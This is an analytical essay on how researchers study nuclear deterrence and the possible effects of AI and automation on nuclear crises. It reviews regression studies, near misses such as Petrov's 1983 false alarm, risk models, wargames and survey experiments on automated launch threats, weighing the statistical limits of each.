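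The drop was implausibly steep. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, report that earlier work made pairs of nuclear states some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. In an account of how they replicated the 2009 study, Bell and Miller (2013) explain that they reproduced its results from the author's own data and code, then traced the size of the effect to a computational error that had inflated it by a factor of several million. With methods they considered more appropriate, pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. (Absurdly large estimates are a known hazard when one group in a regression contains no wars at all, because the calculation then has no finite best answer.)

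A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that nuclear weapons have no effect. In a hypothetical dataset, comparable pairs of states without nuclear weapons fight one war per 1,000 years of coexistence, and the nuclear pairs have coexisted for a combined 800 years. If the weapons made no difference, the expected number of wars among the nuclear pairs would be 0.8, and there would be a 45 percent chance of seeing none. With numbers this small, a single border conflict can change the result. The death toll of the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, for example, was close to the 1,000 battle deaths that researchers usually require to call a conflict a war.

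Bell and Miller also note that nuclear-armed states have other reasons to avoid fighting each other. Most are far apart, and even a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive. A regression can adjust for distance and military strength, but there are few pairs of nuclear-armed states to analyze.

Findings on smaller conflicts have also been mixed. Rauchhaus interpreted his results as supporting the stability–instability paradox, which Johnson's scenarios were meant to examine. Bell and Miller, using data from 1945–2000 (as dated in Bailo and Goldsmith's *Ignore the Paradox*), found no sign of the paradox after accounting for how often each pair of states had clashed before acquiring nuclear weapons. They also found that nuclear-armed states get into more low-level conflicts with non-nuclear ones. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, showed that this second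 finding depends heavily on including every possible pair of states and pooling them in one regression. Suh's analysis instead found that nuclear-armed states are less likely to become targets. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts, which earlier datasets had overlooked, and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in them.

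These studies all draw on the few decades since 1945. Their answers differ because the researchers defined conflict differently and compared different pairs of states.

### Do they help in coercion?

Norland might also want to use its arsenal to push Estmark's troops off the island. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two studies whose findings seemed to conflict on whether this works.

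Matthew Kroenig examined 52 nuclear crisis dyads, each pairing one state with one opponent, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. A later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, also covers 52 dyads and estimates that superior states are over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) examined compellent threats by all kinds of states and concluded that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence".

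Sechser and Fuhrmann later expanded the argument into a book. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book, reports that their data contain 210 compellent threats, and that nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for states without nuclear weapons. The review counts only 10 nuclear successes, which implies about 50 threats by nuclear-armed states. Recoding six of the nuclear-armed states' failures as successes would eliminate the gap.

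Six is a small number, given how much judgment the coding requires. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of scholarly reviews of the book, Kyle Beardsley questioned whether some findings depend on which state is labeled the "challenger", and used the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. The United States looks like the challenger because it demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, but the Soviet Union had changed the situation first by putting them there. Beardsley also raised a selection problem: ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so their record in crises may reflect their ambitions or their neighbors as much as their arsenals.

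In a debate on the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) challenged Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset because weaker states seemed to be better at coercion in some of their results. He thought this so bizarre that the coding had to be wrong. One reader suggested a simpler reason, that weak states avoid crises unless the odds favor them. Kroenig rejected this, but it is the same mechanism as in Fearon's argument. Another post on the blog showed why success rates may be the wrong measure. If strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30 percent, both may succeed half the time, even though the strong states are getting three times as much.

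Kroenig's result has also proved fragile. Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023) describes a reanalysis by Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin, who used crises up to 2010 to test every possible threshold for how much larger an arsenal must be to count as superior. If one extra warhead is enough, superiority is associated with winning, as Kroenig found. If the larger arsenal must be at least twice the size of the smaller, the advantage disappears. In crises where one side had at least eighteen times as many weapons, the weaker state deterred its adversary 82 percent of the time, and at fifty times the stronger side always failed. However, the stronger side arguably won once at that threshold if the Berlin Wall crisis is coded as a contest between the Soviet Union and France, which could build nuclear weapons by then but had no usable ones.

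Fanlo and Sukin tested six ways of coding outcomes and found no reliable benefit from great nuclear superiority with any of them. This makes their negative result more robust than most in this literature. They explain it by arguing that weaker states show more resolve because their survival may be at stake. That explanation is harder to test because nobody measured resolve separately.

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) argues that both camps have neglected strategic selection. When states can foresee a crisis and avoid it, those that still enter it will be well matched, so nobody can predict the winner from their arsenals. Nuclear advantages should matter more when the threat surprises the target. An earlier working version, *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024), puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent.

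### What 81 quiet years can rule out

It is tempting to skip the regressions and treat the long absence of nuclear war as evidence in itself. Simple arithmetic shows how far this goes. If the chance of nuclear use is the same every year and equals p, the chance of getting through 81 years without it is

(1 − p)^81.

If the annual risk of nuclear use were constant at about 3.6 percent, the chance of no use since 1945 would be about 5 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, the record therefore cannot rule out a constant annual risk anywhere from close to zero to about 3.6 percent. At the top of that range, the chance of nuclear use in any given decade would be about 31 percent.

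The real risk was surely not constant, but the calculation treats October 1962 the same as a calm month in the 1990s. A short run of new data can't reveal a change in the risk either. If the risk were 1 percent a year and AI doubled it to 2 percent, the chance of ten quiet years would fall only from 90 to 82 percent. The ratio of these two chances, called a likelihood ratio, is about 1.1. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 47 percent chance after ten quiet years. A ratio of 20, which would be fairly strong evidence, would require almost 300 quiet years.

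### Petrov and the near misses

Because no two countries have fought a nuclear war, some researchers study the occasions when one might have started by mistake. The best-known case involves a warning from a machine.

On the night of September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Soon after midnight, the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Relations between the superpowers were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Petrov had a few minutes to assess the warning, and he judged it to be false. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says he chose not to report it up the chain of command, while other accounts say he reported it as a malfunction.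 The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars had detected nothing, although they could only have seen the missiles later in their flight. He also admitted he had not been sure.

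Petrov had no better sensors than the computer, so he weighed its warning against his own idea of how an American attack would look. This was good reasoning, but it would have misled him if the United States had planned to open a war with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in his position may simply trust the machine.

How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on how rare real attacks are. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year and never misses a real attack, and the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. Then only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Software that cut false alarms to one per decade would raise this to about one in a hundred. An officer should still doubt the alarm, but one who has served for years without seeing a false alarm may have lost the habit of doubting. Researchers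 have tested versions of Petrov's choice in the laboratory.

It is less clear how close the world came to war that night. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several independent systems. Moscow had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim may be true. If it is, Petrov's superiors would probably have waited for the radars and seen no missiles.

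American officers faced similar alarms. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false warnings of the same kind. Both times, the officers checked other sensors and found no missiles.

Such stories are a biased sample, so they don't show that machines generally make the mistakes and people correct them. When software correctly discards a false signal, nobody writes a history of it. If a person had ever trusted a false alarm and launched, few historians might have survived to record the case. People also helped cause some of the errors, including the mix-up of 1979.

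Researchers have listed about 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but experts disagree about how close individual ones came. The absence of war limits how high the average risk per incident could plausibly have been. If each incident had carried a 10 percent chance of war, the chance of surviving all 60 would have been about 0.2 percent. However, an average risk of just under 5 percent can't be ruled out at the 95 percent confidence level. A long list of near misses may mean that the world has been very lucky, or that the safeguards behind each failure work well. The list also depends on what governments have declassified, so an open government may look more accident-prone than a secretive one.

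### Risk models and expert forecasts

Analysts who want a number anyway can break the path to war into steps. A fault tree is a diagram of the events that must occur together, or as alternatives to one another, for an accident to happen. For a war that starts with a false alarm, a very simple version multiplies three quantities:

annual risk = serious false alarms per year × P(staff fail to catch the error) × P(leaders launch, if they believe the alarm).

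If there is one serious alarm every two years and staff miss one error in ten, the annual risk of a mistaken launch depends on how often leaders who believe an alarm decide to launch. The risk is 0.05 percent if they launch 1 percent of the time and 2.5 percent if they launch half the time.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a much more detailed model of this type in 2013, for a war between the United States and Russia. They could take the rate of alarms from American records of the late 1970s and early 1980s. But no leader has ever launched nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm, so they had to estimate the chance that one would from judgment and loose statistical limits. Their estimates of the yearly chance of war therefore ranged from well under 0.1 percent to about 7 percent. The model is more useful for showing which step matters most than for estimating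 the overall risk.

The US National Academies reviewed methods of this kind in a 2023 report on risk analysis for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, requested by Congress. They stressed that little historical data exists, so the analysis must rely heavily on expert judgment and on assumptions that analysts should state openly.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 110 experts and 41 forecasters with strong track records to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. In results published in 2024, the median expert said 5 percent and the median forecaster 1 percent, or roughly 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year if spread evenly over about 21 years. We can't tell from history which group is nearer the truth, because 81 years without such a catastrophe would be 82 percent likely at the experts' rate and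 96 percent likely at the forecasters' rate. The forecasters had done well on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but nobody knows whether that skill carries over to an event that has never happened.

### A record without AI

None of the crises in these datasets involved the kind of AI now under discussion. Schwartz and Horowitz say no historical data exist on the use of automated systems in nuclear coercion. Perimeter comes closest to a precedent, but the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could hardly have influenced what American leaders believed during a crisis. Johnson noted in 2024 that no AI-enabled war between nuclear powers had yet occurred. Militaries have used AI in several recent wars, but this is evidence more about targeting and planning than about nuclear threats.

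A researcher could restart the count from the year AI enters nuclear forces. After three quiet years, the calculation that gave 3.6 percent for the whole period since 1945 could not rule out a risk of 63 percent a year. Nobody believes the risk is that high, but the reasons for rejecting that figure come from the older record and from theory, and applying them means assuming that AI has not changed much, which is the assumption in dispute.

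The best-measured input to the fault tree is the rate of false alarms, but the figures describe sensors and computers from around 1980. AI could change that rate and also the chance that staff catch an error, since they would adapt their habits to the new software. The older record would apply better to whether a leader who believes an alarm decides to launch, because AI would affect that decision less directly, but estimates of that probability were already guesswork.

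Selection would distort the new cases as well. If Norland announced an automated launch system and frightened off opportunists, its remaining crises would be with determined opponents, and automation would look useless or even harmful despite having prevented many other crises. Horowitz expects the most fearful states to automate first, which would be a second source of bias. Researchers can avoid both problems in a wargame by deciding which players get the AI, though the players know that no real missiles will be launched.

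## Wargames with human players

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, said in an interview with the institution that a wargame combines human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario.

### From scenario to debrief

Suppose an institute runs the island crisis as a wargame. Its staff write a scenario describing the two militaries, the landing craft and each government's aims, and seat a Norland team and an Estmark team in separate rooms. Schneider told The Record that she generally forms groups of four to six and gives the players cabinet roles, such as head of state or minister of finance. Each team debates its options and then writes the orders that make up its move.

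Adjudicators compare the two sets of orders and decide what happened. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, describe the practice at the US Naval War College, which has used wargames since 1887. Experts debate questions such as whether an aircraft carrier survived a missile salvo, using agreed tables of combat odds and sometimes dice. The next round starts from their ruling. After the last round, the players explain their reasoning in a debrief. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, consider the debrief essential because much of a game's value lies in how and why players reached their decisions.

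Many research games drop one of the teams. The organizers write Estmark's moves in advance, so every Norland team faces the same ones. This makes the Norland teams easy to compare and leaves little to adjudicate, but researchers don't learn how a human opponent would have responded to Norland's choices.

Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, distinguish games for teaching, for exploring a problem and for answering a specific question. In 1983 an exploratory American game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, credits it with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. But a single game shows only one way a crisis could go. Nobody ran Proud Prophet again, so we don't know whether other players would have stopped short of nuclear war.

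In an experimental wargame, researchers run a game many times while varying one or more features, such as whether a team gets an AI adviser. Goldblum and Reddie want researchers to assign players at random and to publish enough detail for others to repeat the work.

Compton and colleagues doubt that wargames should produce statistics. They see the wargame as a qualitative method, and compare the demand for numbers to criticizing a historian for not using regression analysis. Both sides agree that a one-off game can't measure how often something would happen, but they disagree about whether a game simple enough to repeat hundreds of times still captures what matters in a crisis.

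### RAND's thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, was an early attempt to study AI and deterrence through a wargame. They called the report exploratory and limited it to conventional crises. Its one wargame is set in a future where China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all sides have AI and autonomous weapons.

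Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used this choice to signal resolve. This complicates the usual worry that autonomous weapons make signals harder to read. The tactic resembles brinkmanship, since a commander who lets machines decide when to fire gives up some control over what happens next.

Wong described the play in an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy only one another without anyone caring, but the fighting in the game killed people, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The machines also escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. Wong and her colleagues concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

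One game is weak evidence about how AI affects escalation. A single play that escalates is compatible, at the usual 95 percent standard, with a true escalation rate anywhere from 5 to 100 percent, and there was no matching game without AI. No real autonomous weapons took part either, so the rules or the organizers had to determine what the machines did. The finding that the machines escalated too fast for people to manage therefore partly reflects assumptions built into the game. The players' use of autonomy as a signal is more interesting, because they chose to do it themselves.

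RAND researchers followed up in the same year with two tactical experiments. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game to show how remotely operated and autonomous vehicles might perform in small battles between American and Russian units. Analysts can learn little about deterrence from such a game. Heath (2023) warns in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* against reusing combat games to study deterrence and escalation, which require different information.

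Later wargames have used real AI systems. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, a team playing China in a Taiwan crisis faced one American security council made up of people and another run by AI. China backed down against the human council, but against the AI council it attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion. The institute's analysts suggest that the human council had signaled more willingness to act aggressively, while the AI council had signaled that it wanted to minimize confrontation. If so, the AI weakened deterrence by being too cautious, whereas the usual fear is that AI will be too aggressive. But this was again a single exercise, and Americans played the Chinese side.

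In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), people representing NATO members played against a Russian team run by an off-the-shelf AI system. The game was meant to test how well the AI could stand in for an adversary, so the organizers explicitly declined to evaluate NATO's decision-making.

### What if the rival's AI is a mystery?

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, came much closer to an experiment. Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised the fictional Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had a nuclear second-strike capability.

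The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew how capable this AI was, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Purple followed a script that escalated the crisis step by step, whatever the players did.

In the first round, players responded to a crisis by choosing three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. In the second round, Purple fired missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base and killed four Green advisers. In the third round, Purple struck Green's early-warning radars, satellites and air bases and threatened to use nuclear weapons. After the attacks in each of these two rounds, players rated the nuclear danger of their own response on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large-scale nuclear attack on civilians).

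The two groups' risk ratings did not differ significantly in either round. The groups also did not differ significantly in the mix of measures they chose in the first round, the average severity of those measures, or the parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack. The one significant difference was in the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and those who did not know about it chose a stronger conventional response. The second group argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hoping that a stronger response would make up for what they did not know.

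CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities does not affect how dangerous a crisis seems, though it may affect how people fight. The first claim goes further than the experiment supports, because every player faced a rival with AI. The experiment only compared players who knew about the rival's AI with players who did not. The researchers recommend adding a group whose rival has no AI.

The sample was also too small to support a finding of no difference. With 14 or 15 people in each group, an ordinary statistical test would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect by social science conventions. Players also talked to one another, so one persuasive player could have swayed everyone in the room. If each exercise had one room per group, there were only four separate discussions.

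The risk scale is also hard to interpret because it combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. A player who put the chance of a limited nuclear attack at 2 percent and another who put it at 40 percent might both have picked 4.

The positive result could be due to chance, because CSIS compared the groups on at least six measures. Even if knowledge of the AI had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one would cross the usual 5 percent threshold about a quarter of the time. The players' discussions make the result more believable than the statistics alone, since players linked their reason for hitting harder to the missing information. The third round would be worth repeating with many more groups.

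### Shooting down a drone

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, studied what happens when machines replace people on the battlefield, whereas CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's software. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he ran seven games with 28 players, all with military experience. Each team acted as a planning cell for an American commander after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighboring ally.

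Four randomly assigned teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. Three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. The teams had 30 minutes to write any plan they liked.

None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three teams that lost a crewed plane did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be the crewed-plane teams is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical inference, so he relies more on what the players said. An Army officer whose team had lost a drone joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off".

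The drone teams still took the attack seriously. They worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. The discussions suggest that anger mattered less than the players' estimates of what each response would achieve.

The games couldn't separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of its crew dying. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers, using a similar scenario and varying the pilot's fate. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued or captured alive.

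The RAND players' reaction to the first deaths fits this pattern. So does RAND's suggestion that crewed systems deter better, because an attacker who expects a harsher response to killing people has more reason not to attack. Using drones would then make escalation after an attack less likely but attacks themselves more likely. Lin-Greenberg reports that in another of his wargames players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed planes. If drones were shot down three times as often, they would reduce the total number of strikes only if each shootdown were less than a third as likely to lead to strikes.

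People fly Predators remotely, so the players never had to wonder whether software had chosen the route or whether anybody had ordered the flight. The study is therefore good evidence about the effect of having no pilot aboard, but it provides little evidence about autonomous decisions. When Norland's uncrewed boat rams Estmark's patrol vessel, the people who might die are Estmark's crew.

### A hole in nuclear command

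*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which concerns hacking, is the largest of these studies to involve team deliberation. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with a comparable state. Each team faced one milder and one more intense crisis.

The researchers varied two facts about nuclear command and control, the network through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. Some teams had an exploit, meaning a secret way into the enemy's network, and some learned that their own network had a vulnerability. One group had both, one had neither, and the other two had one each. This design uses every team to measure both effects. If the groups were about equal in size, the researchers could compare some 58 teams with an exploit to 57 without one, then regroup the same teams to measure the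 effect of the vulnerability.

Schneider and colleagues found that vulnerabilities gave teams no immediate incentive to launch their missiles early, which bears directly on the argument that leaders who fear losing their missiles will do so. Vulnerable teams instead leaned toward delegating launch authority to lower commanders in advance or automating the launch. The exploit was more dangerous because it made teams overconfident and more willing to put nuclear forces on alert and to attack the enemy's nuclear forces by other means.

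The vulnerable teams' interest in automation supports Horowitz's prediction about states that doubt their second-strike capability, because the researchers decided which teams were vulnerable, so the insecurity came before the interest in automation. But a team in a game can choose to automate a launch without having to build the system or live with it for twenty years.

Players may not have launched early nuclear strikes because vulnerability creates little pressure to fire first, or because they were so reluctant to use nuclear weapons that moderate pressure had no visible effect. The structure of the network could also matter. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later theoretical paper, argues that highly centralized command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. The game varied whether a network had a vulnerability, but not how the network was built.

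These results and the CSIS study's suggest that "uncertainty" is too broad a term for the theories to use, because a theory that predicts one response to it will have trouble explaining both results. CSIS players who didn't understand the rival's AI attacked harder with conventional weapons, while Schneider's players who doubted their own command network mostly looked for ways to keep their deterrent working. The two games differed in too many other ways for anyone to say why the players responded differently.

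### Hundreds of games online

Andrew Reddie, Bethany Goldblum and their colleagues sought a large number of players. *SIGNAL Game Manual*, by Lakkaraju, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, sets out the rules of an online wargame that the University of California, Berkeley, and the Sandia and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories built for experiments. Players receive cards that represent military capabilities, so researchers can change an arsenal by changing the cards.

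The first question was whether low-yield nuclear weapons, which have less explosive power, make nuclear use more likely. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) reports the experiment, in which both sides had only high-yield weapons in 210 control games and also had weapons with more limited effects in 216 treatment games. Nuclear use was slightly higher in the treatment games, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison gives very little support to the theory that low-yield weapons increase nuclear use, though Goldblum and Reddie have written that they eventually found "some support" for it.

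If players used nuclear weapons in about half of the 426 games, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be nine or ten percentage points. A real increase of five points, which would matter enormously outside a game, could easily go undetected. Having nuclear weapons at all may also matter much more than having a particular kind, or the effects of the extra weapons may have canceled out because both sides had them.

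SIGNAL lets researchers repeat a nuclear wargame hundreds of times, and a future version could replace the warhead card with an AI adviser. However, its players are strangers online who don't argue around a table as a cabinet would.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organization, held a tabletop exercise on how AI in nuclear command systems could affect strategic stability, a topic closer to the question than warheads or drones. Rautenbach praises it as an example of what structured simulations can offer, but notes that it was not an experimental wargame. Such an exercise can reveal risks that nobody had listed, but to test whether AI causes them, the institute would have to run the same crisis with and without AI.

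### Would real leaders do the same?

Players in these games did not face the losses of a real war. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that low stakes and compressed timelines may lead people to take more risks than they would in a real crisis. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games give people a strong bias toward action. Few officers give up a day to play and then choose to wait. Sometimes the rules also require action, as in the second round of the CSIS game, where players had to recommend a military response. Real governments often let an incident pass.

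Purple State was scripted to escalate, so none of the 29 players could have deterred it. In Lin-Greenberg's game, the script had Katunia fire before the teams started playing. Both studies therefore examine what people do after deterrence has failed. To observe a threat succeeding, researchers need a live opponent who is free to back down.

If players in both groups of an experiment are 20 percentage points too willing to strike, neither group's rate is accurate, but the difference between them may be. The comparison becomes biased when the artificial setting affects one group more than the other. For example, a team with secret access to the enemy's network might want to use it before the game ends, while a president would worry about what would happen afterward. This could explain some of the overconfidence that Schneider and colleagues found, and their comparison between groups can't rule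 it out.

Adjudicators, who decide what happens between rounds, are another source of error. Goldblum and Reddie warn that they can steer a game, in the worst case toward the result a sponsor wants. Compton and colleagues reply that players can challenge a human adjudicator's reasoning but tend to accept a computer model's ruling without question. Lin-Greenberg and CSIS avoided much of the problem by using scripts, but this removed the action and reaction through which most theories expect a crisis to escalate.

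It is less clear how much the choice of players matters. Lin-Greenberg cites researchers who found that experts and ordinary people behave differently, and others who think the gap is overstated. Nationality may matter as much as expertise, and CSIS wants more players from outside the United States. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a US–China crisis game, but even an expert game that large included no serving head of government.

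Defenders of wargames argue that the alternatives are worse. Someone who answers a questionnaire has "no skin in the game", Reddie said in the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), whereas a player who can win or lose is more likely to show how they would really respond. Thomas Schelling, who helped plan government wargames, said that a scenario tends to seem real to players who stay immersed in it. Schneider and colleagues add that groups in a game can reproduce the influence of advisers, which a questionnaire answered alone cannot.

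These are good reasons to expect better evidence from games, but there is little direct proof. Lin-Greenberg is one of the few researchers to have tried both methods on nearly the same decision, and his survey and games agreed on which loss provokes a stronger response. That agreement makes his result more credible, but it also means the survey alone would have been enough to establish it, with the games adding the players' reasons.

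Real events also fit Lin-Greenberg's theory. In 2015, Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones, but launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels after Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later. When Iran destroyed an American drone in 2019, Donald Trump said that a person on board would have made a big difference. Lin-Greenberg knew of these episodes when he wrote, so they are more a check on his theory than a successful prediction.

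The most famous testimonial for wargaming comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said that games at the Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. He may have overstated their accuracy, but he could compare those games with an actual war, which no one can do for nuclear wargames.

AI also had a very limited role in most of these games. CSIS players read an estimate of what a rival's software could do, and Schneider's teams could choose to automate a launch. No software advised either group during the crisis, so players had no chance to trust its advice too much or to ignore it when it was right.

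## Experiments on how people respond to AI advice and automated threats

Survey experiments show AI advice to people one at a time. Researchers write two versions of a short story that differ in one respect, give each respondent one at random and ask everyone the same questions. For the island crisis, half the respondents might read that Norland's president controls the missiles and half that software does. With several hundred respondents, the two groups will contain about the same mix of hawks, doves and inattentive people, so a large difference in their average answers probably comes from the difference between the stories.

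Questionnaires are cheap, so researchers can recruit thousands of people, far more than take part in most wargames. But each respondent answers alone, usually about a single moment, and Estmark never replies. Escalation takes at least two moves, so this kind of questionnaire can't show it happening. It can test one step in a theory, such as whether a fact about a threat changes how believable people find the threat.

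### A computer in Moscow

Schwartz and Horowitz used three survey experiments to test one step in the argument that automation strengthens brinkmanship. They asked whether people find a nuclear threat more credible, and are more willing to give in to it, when a computer will carry it out.

The experiment's scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. One group of respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Another read that a computer would make it, with Russia's AI launching automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirmed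 in both versions that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version that the system was on.

Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed a red line. They measured effectiveness by asking whether Britain should join its allies in crossing it.

Schwartz and Horowitz first surveyed 800 members of the British public, in September 2023. On average, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed, or views on military spending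 and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any nuclear threat had already pushed these answers close to the end of the scale.

The statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide may have exaggerated the contrast, since a real system might let a human override it. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this statement when they surveyed about 1,060 more members of the public in February 2024. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat more willing to back down when facing it, but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

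In October 2024, researchers surveyed 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because the sample was small, they showed each MP both versions, in random order, to make a small difference easier to detect.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Was the automated threat more credible? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, 39% for both threats |
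| Were people more willing to back down? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by 9 points |
| Did an accidental launch seem likelier? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

The MPs were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, even though they did not find it more credible. This fits poorly with the theory that people back down because they find automated threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of the chance of a launch when a computer was in charge. In the simple brinkmanship model, though, only the average estimate matters. An MP who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10 or 70 percent should make the same choice as one who is certain it is 40 percent. This explanation therefore requires MPs to dislike uncertainty itself, which the model leaves out. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that MPs could more easily justify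 retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine, but they tested neither idea.

Another possibility is that MPs who saw both versions guessed what the researchers hoped to find. That seems less likely, because the same guess should have raised the credibility ratings they gave.

The public may also have found the automated threat more credible for a reason other than the one in the theory. In the theory, automation makes a threat credible because the leader can no longer stop it from being carried out. But respondents may have concluded that a leader who gives a computer control of nuclear weapons is reckless, which would make the threat more credible even if he could switch the computer off. A future survey could test these explanations by telling some respondents that Putin kept an override and others that he did not.

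### A stronger threat can still be more dangerous

These surveys help estimate whether automated threats prevent wars or cause them. In the brinkmanship model, leaving accidents aside, automation lowers the risk of war only if it reduces the share of targets that stand firm by a larger factor than it raises the chance of a launch. In the 2023 survey, between 42 and 47 percent of respondents supported crossing Putin's line. Suppose 47 percent did so when Putin was in control and 42 percent when the computer was. Automation would then reduce the risk only if it raised the chance of a launch by less than about 12 percent, for example from 40 percent to less than 45 percent.

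Respondents thought that automation raised the chance by 12.3 percentage points, which is above this limit whatever the starting level. If they were right, and if governments split the same way respondents did (both large assumptions), automated threats would succeed in slightly more crises and cause more nuclear wars, even without counting any extra accidents.

In their later essay, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and note that large shares of both MPs and the public did not change their views. The scenario may have made it hard for any threat to succeed, because Britain has its own nuclear weapons and NATO has promised to defend Estonia. But Russia's willingness to bear huge losses in Ukraine may have made its threats easier to believe.

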